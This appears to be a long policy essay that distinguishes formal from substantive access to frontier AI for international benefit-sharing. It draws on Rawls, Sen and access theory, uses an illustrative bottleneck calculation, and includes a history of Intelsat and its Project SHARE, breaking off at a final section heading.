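# Formal and Substantive Access to Frontier AI, and What the Difference Means for International Benefit-Sharing

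## What it means to share the benefits of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in most countries are allowed to use at least some of them, often for free. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines international AI benefit-sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader ...". United Nations bodies, governments and AI companies have all called for some form of it, for partly different reasons. Much of what benefit-sharing requires depends on how much people gain from being allowed to use a model.

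Suppose two midwives, one at a hospital in a rich city and one at a clinic in a poor rural district, use the same free AI chatbot. Each asks about a woman late in pregnancy who has headaches and swollen legs. The chatbot sensibly tells both that the woman may have pre-eclampsia, which can be fatal, and that she needs a blood pressure check, laboratory tests and a doctor's examination that day. The city hospital can do all of this in an hour or two. The rural midwife had to wait for a signal before she could ask, her clinic has no laboratory and lost power at noon, and the nearest doctor is half a day away by bus.

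The two women are invented, but the rural clinic's problems are common. Close to 1 billion people in low- and lower-middle-income countries depend on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none, according to the WHO's *Electricity in health-care facilities*, and rural facilities are worse off than urban ones in the same country. Mobile data in Zimbabwe costs so much that the makers of a pregnancy chatbot put it on WhatsApp, RFI reported in *Zimbabwe* (2026), because most people keep a WhatsApp data bundle even when they cannot afford to search the web. The country had about 22 health workers per 10,000 people in 2022, less than half the number the WHO recommends. The chatbot's advice may also suit one clinic better than the other. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a medical tool in Nigeria that was trained on data from rich countries and recommended far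 more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted.

Both midwives have formal access to the chatbot, since no law or company keeps them from using it. They differ in substantive access, which is what they can gain from it. Good design can reduce this difference. In Kenya, the health organisation Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free AI service that answers pregnant women's questions by text message on any basic phone. It receives some 15,000 questions a day, according to WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and passes them to a nurse, who can look up the woman's earlier questions and call her. A model alone would not have achieved this, as Jacaranda has spent years on the software and still has to staff the help desk.

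### How a model reaches a user

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that encode what it has learned. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Spending has since grown enormously, and the World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to put more than $750 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. Very few countries can afford to compete. The others have to use frontier models that someone else has built, which they can access in three ways.

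Most people use frontier AI through an application such as ChatGPT. This requires a phone or computer, an internet connection and an account, and the provider's machines do the computing. OpenAI lifted the cap on text messages for free users in August 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits on other tools, including file and image uploads. A midwife would need those uploads to ask about a photograph of a test strip. A free account also may not include the best model. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* noted that free users could not choose the stronger reasoning model of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ordinary conversations. When GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced it for paid and institutional plans. A subscription that seems affordable in a rich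 country can be unaffordable elsewhere. At $20 a month, the price in January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

Organisations that want to build their own service, as Jacaranda did, can use an application programming interface (API), a paid connection through which a program sends text to a model on the provider's computers and receives the result. The organisation needs programmers and a steady internet connection, but no chips. OpenAI charges by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. A million tokens make roughly eight or nine books. OpenAI lists its smallest GPT-6 model, Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and its largest, Astra, at $10 and $50.

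How affordable these prices are depends on the user's income. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18, about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. On the same income figures, that amount of text would now cost more than half of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia with Astra and well under 1% with Luna. The API bill may therefore hardly matter for a service that answers simple questions, but it still matters a great deal for work that only the strongest model can do.

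The remaining way is to download the weights. Several developers publish them for anyone to run or adapt, and the available models include DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The download is free, but running a large model means buying or renting powerful computers, paying for electricity and employing people to maintain the system. A user who runs the model controls it. A ministry of health, for example, can keep patients' data on its own machines and train the model further in a local language, and no company can later switch it off. People who study misuse worry about this permanence, because a developer who discovers a danger cannot withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

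Small models need far fewer resources. Nuru, an application that can run offline on a phone, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural extension officers did. But it performs one narrow task and is not frontier AI.

### What counts as sharing

Dennis and colleagues' definition covers only "efforts", so it excludes benefits that markets spread on their own. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the same distinction between passive diffusion and deliberate mechanisms in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. Dennis and colleagues' definition is also broader than it may look, because it concerns access to benefits rather than access to models. A cash payment from AI profits would qualify even if the recipient never used a computer.

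*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, an earlier workshop paper with the same three-part scheme, refers to speeding the "spread" of benefits, where the 2025 report refers to "access" to them. The two words suggest different tests, though the change may not matter. One would judge the spread of benefits by who ended up healthier or richer, whereas a programme could claim to have widened access as soon as it opened an account for the rural midwife.

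It is less clear whether wiring her clinic would count. Dennis and colleagues say that electricity, internet connections and devices affect how well any kind of sharing works, but they don't make detailed proposals for providing them. Yet they also list digital infrastructure among the promising, low-risk things that donors could fund immediately. In *World Health Day 2026*, SEforALL, an organisation that works on energy access, gives an estimate, made with the WHO, the World Bank and the renewable-energy agency IRENA, that bringing reliable power to every health facility would take $4.9 billion of investment. That is less than 1% of what the American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure this year.

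Dennis and colleagues group the options for sharing AI's benefits by stage of production. The earliest stage is sharing development resources: compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of how to train models. For example, the Canadian AI company Cohere shared data through its Aya project, which collected text in dozens of languages underrepresented in existing datasets and made it public for others to train on. These resources go first to a country's engineers, and benefit its farmers and patients only if the engineers build something useful.

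The next form of sharing is access to finished systems, through free or subsidised accounts, cheaper APIs or open weights. Through *Horizon 1000*, a pilot announced in January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to health care in African countries, beginning with Rwanda. They aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028. This mix of support suggests that a programme sharing access to a model also has to pay for people who can adapt it to a clinic's work.

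The last benefit to share is the financial proceeds. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause of 2019, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. They would make the promise early, while its expected cost is still low. Recipients could spend the money on AI or on anything else, which is the advantage of cash over in-kind benefits.

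Wiaterek and Snoeij adopt the definition but call both of its central ideas contested. "Sharing" can describe a relation of dependence, and talk of "benefits" can hide that some of the wealth came from the countries now due to receive a portion of it. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research and have usually failed to obtain the resulting products in return. The objection explains why a government might turn down a generous-looking offer, or at least want to know who can end it, though it does not show that AI will go the same way.

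### Why anyone would share

One motive for sharing AI's benefits is to improve growth and human welfare in low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank classifies as those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and many of their countries are short of doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, who take decades to train. The World Bank makes the case for AI on these grounds, arguing in its report that tools adapted to local conditions could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It gives the example of the Indian state of Telangana, where AI weather forecasts let some small farmers save as much as $560 each.

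A second motive is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. At their New Delhi summit in September 2026, the BRICS governments, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for wider access to AI resources. *Balancing the AI revolution*, an ITWeb column on the summit, describes the fear behind such calls that poorer countries will supply data and buy the finished product while others decide what to build. Free accounts do little to ease that fear.

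A state with leading AI companies may also share for geopolitical reasons, to win customers or allies or to bring other countries into agreements on safety. From 2020 to 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI. The sum is small, but the financing is clearly meant to give foreign buyers the technology while helping American firms win sales over Chinese competitors.

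These motives can conflict within a single programme. A donor country might offer a health ministry cheap cloud computing on condition that the ministry uses no other provider. A development economist might welcome the offer because it would help patients. The donor's foreign ministry would like the condition best, while an official in the recipient country who had hoped to build a domestic industry would see the offer as creating the dependence that sharing was meant to reduce. Dennis and colleagues concede that coercive leverage over the recipient counts as a harm under the second motive but can count as a success under the third.

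### If AI comes to do much of the work

Poorer countries might miss out on gains from frontier AI, and they could also lose income they already have. The possibility of such losses makes benefit-sharing considerably more important.

World Bank estimates suggest that, for now, poorer countries have much to gain from generative AI and little to fear from automation compared with rich countries. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, where more people do office work that current models handle well. The shares of jobs in which AI could make workers more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7% respectively (World Bank, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, 2026).

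But some jobs can matter more to an economy than their share of total employment suggests. Many low- and middle-income countries rely on exporting labour-intensive goods and services that would cost more to produce elsewhere. A company in London, for example, hires a call centre in Manila because wages there are lower. If software can do the same work for less, the company will stop hiring the call centre and instead pay whoever owns the model and the data centre, probably outside the Philippines. Smarter robots could likewise take work from factories that compete on cheap labour.

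It is hard to tell whether this has begun. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. Of the other studies that the World Bank reviewed, some suggest that AI may increase outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect. Even a real fall on one platform might not extend to call centres or factories.

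A country that lost such work would not necessarily end up poorer overall, because automation also makes goods and services cheaper, for buyers in Manila as well as in London. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies. The gain in advanced economies is three times as large in percentage points.

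Wiaterek and Snoeij consider a more drastic change, in which AI is as consequential as an industrial revolution and output soars while wages plummet. Economists disagree about whether that could happen. If it did, a government with large AI companies on its territory could tax their owners to support people who had lost their jobs. A government without such companies would have a far weaker claim on the profits. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect inequality between countries to get less attention than inequality within them, because politicians have stronger reasons to look after their own citizens. A country without large AI companies might have access to every model in the world and still grow poorer, since skill in using AI would not by itself restore demand for its labour.

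Use of AI already differs widely between countries, even where people are permitted to use it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, although OpenAI offered the service in most of the world. These figures cover only internet users, so a lack of internet access cannot explain the whole gap. If every legal and commercial barrier to the best models were removed, how much of AI's benefit would reach poorer countries, and what would benefit-sharing have to provide for them to receive the rest?

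## Formal access and substantive access defined

A person or country has formal access to a technology when no law, licence, regional block or provider's decision stops them from using it. They have substantive access when they have the money, equipment, skills and institutions they need to benefit from it.

Prices can be hard to classify under these definitions. OpenAI sets the price of a subscription, but it would give access to a nurse who cannot afford one if she had the money. One way to settle such cases is to ask whether the barrier would remain if she had all the money, equipment and skill she needed. A regional block would remain, so it limits formal access. The subscription fee would no longer stop her, so it limits substantive access, as does a missing power line.

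Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) divide access differently in *Agentic Inequality*, a paper on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. They group infrastructure with legal permission and commercial availability, and treat affordability, digital literacy and language as a separate layer. For benefit-sharing, it is more useful to keep legal permission as its own category, because a government can lift a ban much faster than it can build a power grid.

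People who write about AI also tend to use "release" and "access" interchangeably, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out. Releasing a model determines only what is available and to whom. Whether anyone benefits also depends on what the paper calls resourcing, usability and utility, which roughly mean whether people can afford to run the system, whether they can operate it, and whether it is useful to them.

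### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is older than frontier AI. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) separates liberty from the worth of liberty. A citizen's liberty is what the rules let her do and forbid others to stop her from doing. Its worth to her depends on how far she can pursue her aims within those rules. On this view, poverty and ignorance reduce the worth of her liberty but leave the liberty itself intact. Rawls wants everyone to have equal basic liberties, but he accepts that their worth will differ, provided that the worst-off would be even less able to pursue their aims without the inequality.

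Rawls also warns that compensating people for the lower worth of a liberty is different from making an unequal liberty equal. Similarly, a grant for computers would not undo a ban on using the best AI models. He was writing about liberties such as freedom of conscience, and a chatbot account is not a liberty of that kind, so only the structure of his argument carries over to AI.

In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed comparing people by their "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, eat properly and take part in community life. Rawls had compared them by the goods they hold, such as income and opportunities, and Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this focus on goods. He argued that people need different amounts of the same goods, depending on their health, climate, location, working conditions and body size. A disabled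 man, for example, may be unable to get about on an income that is ample for his neighbour.

Sen's later work explains the difference between the two men through conversion factors, the personal, social or environmental conditions that determine how much a person can do with a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a bicycle, which provides little mobility to someone who never learned to ride, to a woman whose society disapproves of women cycling, or to anyone without decent roads. With a chatbot, the equivalents might be the midwife's reading ability, her supervisor's willingness to let her act on its advice, and her phone signal.

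Ribot and Peluso, who study forests and the people who live from them, started from property law. In *A Theory of Access* (2003), they defined access as "the ability to benefit from things". They deliberately chose "ability" over "right" because someone can hold a legal right to harvest a forest and still earn nothing from it, for lack of labour or a market. *Access revisited*, the introduction to a journal issue on the theory, lists the means by which people get this ability, including legal and customary rights, theft, technology, capital, markets, labour, knowledge, authority and social identity.

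All three approaches separate permission from ability, but they would judge some cases differently. Suppose a government gives two neighbours with equal incomes the same phone and data allowance, and one of them is blind. Rawls assumes, as a simplification, that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range, so he takes equal incomes as adequate evidence that both can do as much in their private lives. Sen would count the blind neighbour as worse off until she had, say, a screen reader that worked in her language. Ribot and Peluso would ask who can switch the phones off and what that person gets in return for leaving them on.

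Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, argues that Rawls and Sen are closer than this suggests, because the worth of a liberty and a capability are essentially the same idea. Lowry thinks they mainly disagree over what a state may publicly rank as valuable. Rawls can accept public measures of success in politics, school and work, but not in private life, where citizens disagree about what is good. If Lowry is right, a Rawlsian government could measure whether its citizens can use AI to study or find work, but should not measure whether they can use it for companionship or prayer. Sen could allow a government to measure more uses once its society had agreed on them.

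Substantive access is closest to Ribot and Peluso's notion of access, since it concerns the ability to gain from one particular thing. A capability is broader. A woman with a good doctor nearby can have the capability to be healthy without any access to AI, and it would be strange to call her deprived just because she lacks that access.

### Adoption, benefit and control

Adoption means that people use a technology. It is easier to measure than their ability to use it, and is reasonable evidence of that ability. Hardly any internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by early 2025, and it is unlikely that all the others had considered it and decided against it. But people can adopt a tool without benefiting from it. A clinic that ordered every test the Nigerian medical tool recommended would have adopted AI, but might be worse off.

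Benefit is the gain itself, such as a saved harvest or an illness caught early. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they explicitly ask for more than the opportunity. By their standard, a country where everyone could gain from AI but few did would still fall short. Substantive access is a less demanding goal, and it leaves people free to refuse. Its weakness is that a government can say its citizens are able to benefit when hardly any do, and outsiders will find this hard to disprove.

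In Ribot and Peluso's terms, whoever controls access can decide whether others have it, and everyone else has to spend money or effort to maintain theirs. A company that runs an API has control, while a health ministry that pays the monthly bill maintains its access. Control does not guarantee a gain. *Revisiting A Theory of Access*, Myers and Hansen's review of work that cites the theory, quotes the remark that an empty field yields little, however well its owner keeps others off it. Similarly, a ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model gains little if it employs nobody who can run it.

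### Four hard cases

A student in a country where an AI service is blocked may get help with her chemistry homework by using a virtual private network, which disguises her location. She has substantive access without formal access. A definition based on rights would exclude her, whereas Ribot and Peluso's covers illegal and unauthorised routes too. Her access is still worse than an authorised student's, because the provider may close her account without warning and she can hardly complain. If her own government imposed the block, she may also risk punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats a similar risk as a loss of real freedom for women who live near a polling station but face violence if they vote. A hospital in her city could not easily sign a contract for a service it had to reach covertly. A block may therefore stop few determined individuals while shutting out the institutions through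 which most people would benefit.

A teacher who could use AI but declines, perhaps because she likes writing her own lessons, has both kinds of access. In Sen's approach, a person who is able to vote but stays at home still has the capability. Sharp and colleagues likewise note that some people avoid agents for ethical or practical reasons. It is hard to tell this teacher apart from a colleague who says she isn't interested because the chatbot is useless in her language, or because she long ago stopped expecting new technology to be for her. Lowry describes a way to make this distinction for groups. If the people who don't use something come from all parts of society, they are probably choosing not to. If most of them are rural, or women, or speakers of one language, something is probably preventing them. This is sensible, although a group can also share a good reason for refusing.

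A third person, a farmer, never uses AI directly. She hears on the radio that the rains will be late, and plants later. An AI model produced the forecast, and she gains from it, as some farmers in Telangana have. Sen's vocabulary covers gains that come through other people. Lowry gives the example of an infant who "achieves" being well nourished because a parent feeds it well. Unlike the infant, the farmer has to decide whether to trust the forecast, and she can act on it only if she has seed and labour at the right time. She therefore seems to have substantive access to AI forecasting, through the weather service and the radio station, but not to AI for any other purpose. Her cousin in town, who pays less for grain because the harvest was good, benefits from AI without having access to it, since he would get the lower price whatever he knew or decided.

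The last case is a country whose clinics, schools and businesses make excellent use of a foreign model, but whose supplier could cut it off tomorrow. Today the country has formal and substantive access, but it lacks control. Some philosophers would say that it also lacks real freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several scholars liken capability to freedom as non-domination, the view that people are unfree while someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. It is clearer to call the country's access insecure than to deny that it is substantive, because if the possibility of a cut-off ruled out substantive access, hardly any country would have it for anything it imports. How much this insecurity matters depends on the alternatives. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer other resources to rely more heavily on agents,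 and so to suffer more when a service fails. The same is likely to be true of countries.

### Multiplying the conditions

Health researchers have measured access in stages for decades. Tanahashi's 1978 scheme, summarised in *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar*, counts the people for whom a service is available, then those who can use it, are willing to use it, do use it, and receive effective care. *Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services in hard-to-reach areas* applied a version of this scheme to antenatal care in Bangladesh. Availability was 75%. About 50% of women lived within an hour of a health centre, 33.5% used the service, 13.6% received adequate care, and none received care that the researchers classed as effective. Measuring only availability would have made the service look much better than it was.

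The same approach works for AI. Imagine a country of 10,000 adults where a person must meet five conditions to benefit from an AI service. She must be permitted to use it, have an internet connection, be able to pay, know a language it is offered in, and have the skill to use its answers. All the numbers here are invented. Each percentage is a share of the people who met all the conditions above it, as in the Tanzanian study *Identifying implementation bottlenecks for maternal and newborn health interventions in rural districts*, where each stage is conditional on the one before.

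| Condition | Share who meet it | People remaining | Final total if everyone met this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 90% | 9,000 | 600 |
| Connected | 60% | 5,400 | 900 |
| Able to pay | 50% | 2,700 | 1,080 |
| Served in their language | 80% | 2,160 | 675 |
| Skilled | 25% | 540 | 2,160 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.054, so 540 people have substantive access. All 540 benefit only if they all choose to use the service and it works for them. Nearly 95% of the population lacks substantive access, even though no single share in the table looks disastrous.

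A short derivation gives the last column. Let *p* be the share who meet one condition, and let *R* be the product of all the other shares. The proportion of people with substantive access is *p* × *R*. If everyone met that condition and nothing else changed, the proportion would rise to *R*, an increase by a factor of *R* ÷ (*p* × *R*) = 1/*p*. This factor is larger when *p* is smaller. Training everyone in the example multiplies the total by 4, while lifting the remaining bans multiplies it by 1.11 and adds only 60 people.

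The effects of improvements also multiply. Making the service free to all would add 540 people and training everyone would add 1,620, a combined gain of 2,160 if the two programmes work separately. Doing both for the same population would multiply the original total by 8, adding 3,780 people. A donor who evaluated either programme by itself would therefore underrate it.

Formal access still matters. If the permitted share were zero, the total would be zero too, apart from people like the chemistry student, whom the calculation leaves out. Permission can also be the scarcest condition. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who used obstetric forceps from the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published details of a similar instrument in 1723, and within a decade forceps were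 becoming standard practice in Europe. Other practitioners presumably lacked only the design, and open access achieves the most in conditions like these.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The scarcest condition may not be the best one to spend money on, because costs differ. Suppose that training costs $100 a person, or $162,000 for the 1,620 people who would gain access, and that adding the missing languages costs $10,000 and gives 135 more people access. Adding the languages then costs about $74 a person, which makes it the better buy even though language is one of the least scarce conditions in the table. Translation also has to be done only once for all the speakers of a language, including those in other countries, whereas training has to be paid for again with each new person.

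Which condition counts as scarcest also depends on how the analyst divides the conditions. An analyst could split "skilled", at 25%, into "literate", at 50%, and "trained", at 50% of the literate. Fixing either one would then only double the total, the same as fixing the price. An analyst could therefore strengthen the case for training by keeping "skilled" as one condition, or the case for subsidies by splitting it.

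A more serious problem is that the shares affect one another. People who are still offline are usually poorer than those already connected. If only a quarter of the newly connected could pay, connecting everyone in the example would add 180 people instead of 360. Multiplying figures from separate national surveys is unreliable for the same reason. If 60% of people are online and 50% can afford the service, multiplying gives 30%, but if everyone who can afford it is already online, the share who are both online and able to pay is 50%. The Bangladeshi figures call for the same caution, because the share of women living within an hour of a health centre is 50.3% for antenatal care, iron supplements and deliveries alike. The availability of these services differs, so 50.3% cannot be a share of only the women for whom each service was available.

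AI itself could change some of the shares. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to delegate harder tasks in ordinary language. An experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), partly supports this. It concludes that AI may strongly equalise performance on assisted tasks when everyone has the same access, but it found that how well people used AI still varied with their education. Language could work in the same way as skill. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests that how well models perform across languages may determine whether AI widens digital divides or helps people bypass them.

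Multiplication also implies that every improvement helps at least a little. That is plausible for a large population, where some people lack only a connection and others lack only money, but it can be quite wrong for a single clinic. Suppose the rural midwife can ask the chatbot 50 questions a day, but has test strips for 5 patients and transport to the hospital for 2. If every patient needs all three, she can fully help only 2. Doubling the questions or the strips changes nothing, while adding transport helps until the strips run out. Economists call such inputs strict complements, and the result depends on the scarcest one instead of their product. A donor who keeps upgrading the chatbot at that clinic is therefore wasting money.

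Ribot and Peluso would probably object to this exercise. They hold that no general model of access is possible, because each case has its own history and struggles over power. They have a point, since the table can show where people drop out but not why half of the connected population cannot pay, or who profits from the price. Answering those questions takes the sort of local study that they recommend.

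### How far the idea stretches

A sceptic could say that substantive access has no natural limit. To gain from AI, a midwife needs electricity, the power company needs a solvent government, the government needs taxpayers, and taxpayers need schools and roads. "Substantive access to AI" would then mean the same as economic development, and AI benefit-sharing would fail unless it ended poverty.

Looking for a definition that everyone accepts would not help much. As Ribot wrote in *Say What You Mean* (2004), conceptual clarity is about internal consistency and not necessarily about consensus. One can draw a consistent boundary by naming the user and the use, starting from a place where that use already works, and considering what would happen if one thing at a time were removed. In the city hospital, a midwife asks a chatbot about a possible case of pre-eclampsia and the woman gets treatment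 the same day. Without power, a laboratory or a doctor, the chatbot's advice would do the patient much less good, so these are complements of the AI service, meaning things it needs alongside it to be useful. Without the good secondary school nearby, the patient would do just as well that day. The school matters to the city for other reasons, but its absence elsewhere is not a lack of access to this use of AI.

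The test still includes some large items, such as a passable road to the hospital. An AI programme doesn't have to build the road, because it would mostly carry people and goods that have nothing to do with AI, and a transport ministry is better placed to plan it. The programme does have to check whether the road exists, and choose a different use for the chatbot if it doesn't. In a district with no way of reaching a doctor, advice on nutrition during pregnancy might do more good than advice on emergencies.

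One drawback of this boundary is that access must be judged separately for each use and each kind of user, so nobody can say without qualification that a country "has access to AI". Another is that whoever picks the uses has a good deal of power. A provider could choose homework help in English, find few complements missing, and announce that access was nearly universal. Sen acknowledged a similar difficulty in his own proposal, since the weight each capability deserves depends on the society. The midwives and farmers, or at least their own governments, should therefore have a large say in which uses count.

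## Arrival and use of earlier technologies: satellites, laptops and two centuries of data

The founders of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, wanted every country to be able to use it. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, traces this aim to a 1961 United Nations General Assembly resolution calling for satellite communication "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". The United States and a group of mostly rich allies created the organisation in 1964, and any member state of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join. By 1969 its satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build human-level AI. Pelton, in *INTELSAT*,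 counted 110 members in the mid-1980s and 170 countries and territories using the service, which non-members could also buy.

Nearly every country therefore had formal access to the satellites. Far fewer could do much with them.

### What a country needed on the ground

Intelsat owned only the satellites. A country that wanted to use them had to supply an earth station (a large dish antenna with its transmitters and receivers), telephone lines from the station to its towns, and staff to keep everything working. ComSat (1965), the American company that managed the system in its early years, put the cost of building a station with an 85-foot dish at about $3 million, or as much as $6 million with permanent buildings and roads. At $3 million, a station cost $15,000 per circuit for a country that needed 200 telephone circuits, and $300,000 per circuit for one that needed 10.

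*Twenty years of international satellite communication* explains that the dishes had to be large partly because Intelsat's satellites sent out broad beams, so that many countries could connect through the same beam. Engineers could have moved some of the cost from the ground into space by building more powerful satellites. ComSat estimated that the 30-foot dishes on ships supporting the Apollo moon missions needed about 16 times as much spending on satellites per channel as 85-foot dishes did. For a country with a single station, a large dish was cheaper overall, and Intelsat's satellites suited that arrangement. For a country that wanted to send television to hundreds of villages, it made more sense to pay for a powerful satellite and put up small receive-only stations at $100,000 to $150,000 each.

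Such a station did little for people who had no telephone. Pelton tells of an Indian farmer who walked for seven days with his ox to collect fertiliser, found that the depot had run out, and walked home. A telephone within five kilometres would have saved him most of the trouble. An international satellite circuit would not have helped him unless somebody had also connected his district and the depot.

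Heather Hudson, in *Access to Information Resources*, described how rare such connections were in the mid-1980s. Sri Lanka had the most telephones of the ten low-income countries in her table, at 7 for every 1,000 people. Bangladesh, Mali and Burundi each had 1. Tokyo had more telephones than all of Africa. Most telephones in poorer countries were in cities, although people in the countryside had further to travel if they couldn't call.

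Hudson also expected 7 of the 34 low-income countries (21%) to take part in domestic or regional satellite services by the end of 1985, compared with 26 middle-income countries (41%). About 52% of people in low-income countries lived in a participating country, but the figure falls to 15% without India and China.

Eighteen developing countries leased capacity from Intelsat for domestic use. Seven of them exported oil, and only three were among the least developed countries. The leases mostly improved links to provincial capitals, because the satellites were poorly suited to carrying a few calls cheaply to each of many remote places.

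Some of the absent countries may have had little use for a domestic satellite. Burundi, for example, is small enough to cover with ordinary radio links. But it had one telephone per 1,000 people, so it had clearly not achieved widespread telephone service by cheaper means. Lack of money was a large part of the difficulty. Hudson cites an estimate by the Maitland Commission, an international inquiry into telecommunications, that developing countries needed at least $4 billion a year on top of the $8 billion that went into their networks in 1983.

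Intelsat's fee typically made up 8% or less of what a customer paid for a complete international circuit, according to Pelton, who cited the figure to defend Intelsat against the charge of overcharging. If Intelsat had given its capacity away and every telephone company had passed on the saving, a $10 call would still have cost at least $9.20. Some of the remaining price was avoidable, because many national telephone companies were monopolies and could add a healthy profit. Cheaper satellites would not have removed that profit, which was for national governments to deal with.

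### Sixteen months of free satellite time

In the 1980s, Intelsat's Project SHARE (Satellites for Health and Rural Education) offered developing countries free satellite time over 16 months for tests and demonstrations. Hudson considered the free time "a very minor component" of what a project needed.

A health ministry that wanted to use the offer to train rural nurses would first have had to plan the project with the telecommunications authority, which might never have worked with the ministry. It would then have had to persuade an aid agency to pay for staff and equipment, wait for the agency's next funding cycle, and order and install the equipment. Hudson thought it highly unlikely that anyone could do all this in 16 months, or even in two years. Officials also had little reason to try if the service might stop when the free period ended.

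SHARE did better than this might suggest. Pelton's *The Power of Satellite as a Tool of Education* (2019), written for the International Institute of Communications, reports more than 30 projects between 1983 and 1987, and SHARE continued until 1988. In China, the organisers helped to start education and health projects with 37 remote earth stations. Trucks took the equipment and portable generators as far as they could, and local people carted them the rest of the way. The network eventually reached ten million students and villagers and nearly a million teachers. Pelton's account is not an independent evaluation, because he helped to launch SHARE, and he admits that people tend to embellish their past successes.

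China's experience still fits Hudson's argument fairly well. The free satellite time was useful where a communications ministry and a state broadcaster could organise the rest, and the organisers had to extend the scheme well beyond its original period. The projects that survived their trials were those with local programming, which satellite time could not provide. Other donors planned for longer from the start. The American aid agency's Rural Satellite Program ran from 1981 to 1987 and set up audio-conferencing networks in Indonesia, the West Indies and Peru, according to *Education via satellite*. The networks relied on telephone-based equipment, and in Peru they were used to train health workers, teachers and agricultural advisers.

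### How satellite design lowered costs on the ground

Opening Intelsat to everyone did matter. The American government expected that, without an international system, the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly network for rich countries, using satellites at medium altitude. Those satellites move across the sky, so a ground station has to follow one and then switch to the next. A geostationary satellite circles the earth once a day, high above the equator, and so appears to stay still. It can serve a third of the globe, and a station can keep its dish pointed at one spot. Forethought lists simple, portable ground stations among the reasons the American military preferred this design. Intelsat's geostationary orbit widened formal access by covering poor countries, and also made the system cheaper for them to use.

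Even one station in a capital could be valuable. Pelton reports that exporters in Tonga who negotiated by satellite got prices as much as 30% higher, while import prices fell by a similar amount. He does not say how anyone ruled out other causes, but it makes sense that island traders would gain from hearing more than one offer.

By the mid-1980s Intelsat offered a data service that worked with terminals about two feet across, and it had designed other terminals for rural telephone service. In Alaska, the state government persuaded RCA to adjust the settings of its satellites so that 4.5-metre dishes could provide telephone service. More than 100 villages were using such dishes when Hudson wrote. She wanted Intelsat to make a similar change for the Pacific islands and to add stronger regional beams for Africa and Latin America. Unlike many islanders, the Alaskan villagers had a government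 with the money and standing to negotiate on their behalf.

Intelsat's pricing rules also helped. It could not charge poor countries more than rich ones for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor countries too. Adjusted for inflation, its charges in the mid-1980s were about one-twentieth of their 1965 level. When Intelsat was privatized in the 2000s, its new owners took on contracts to keep serving poorly connected countries without raising their rates. Katkin judged that these countries were unlikely to lose their service. However, the system now came under American law, and some governments feared that Washington could use this to cut off its enemies.

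### Measuring when a technology arrives and how much people use it

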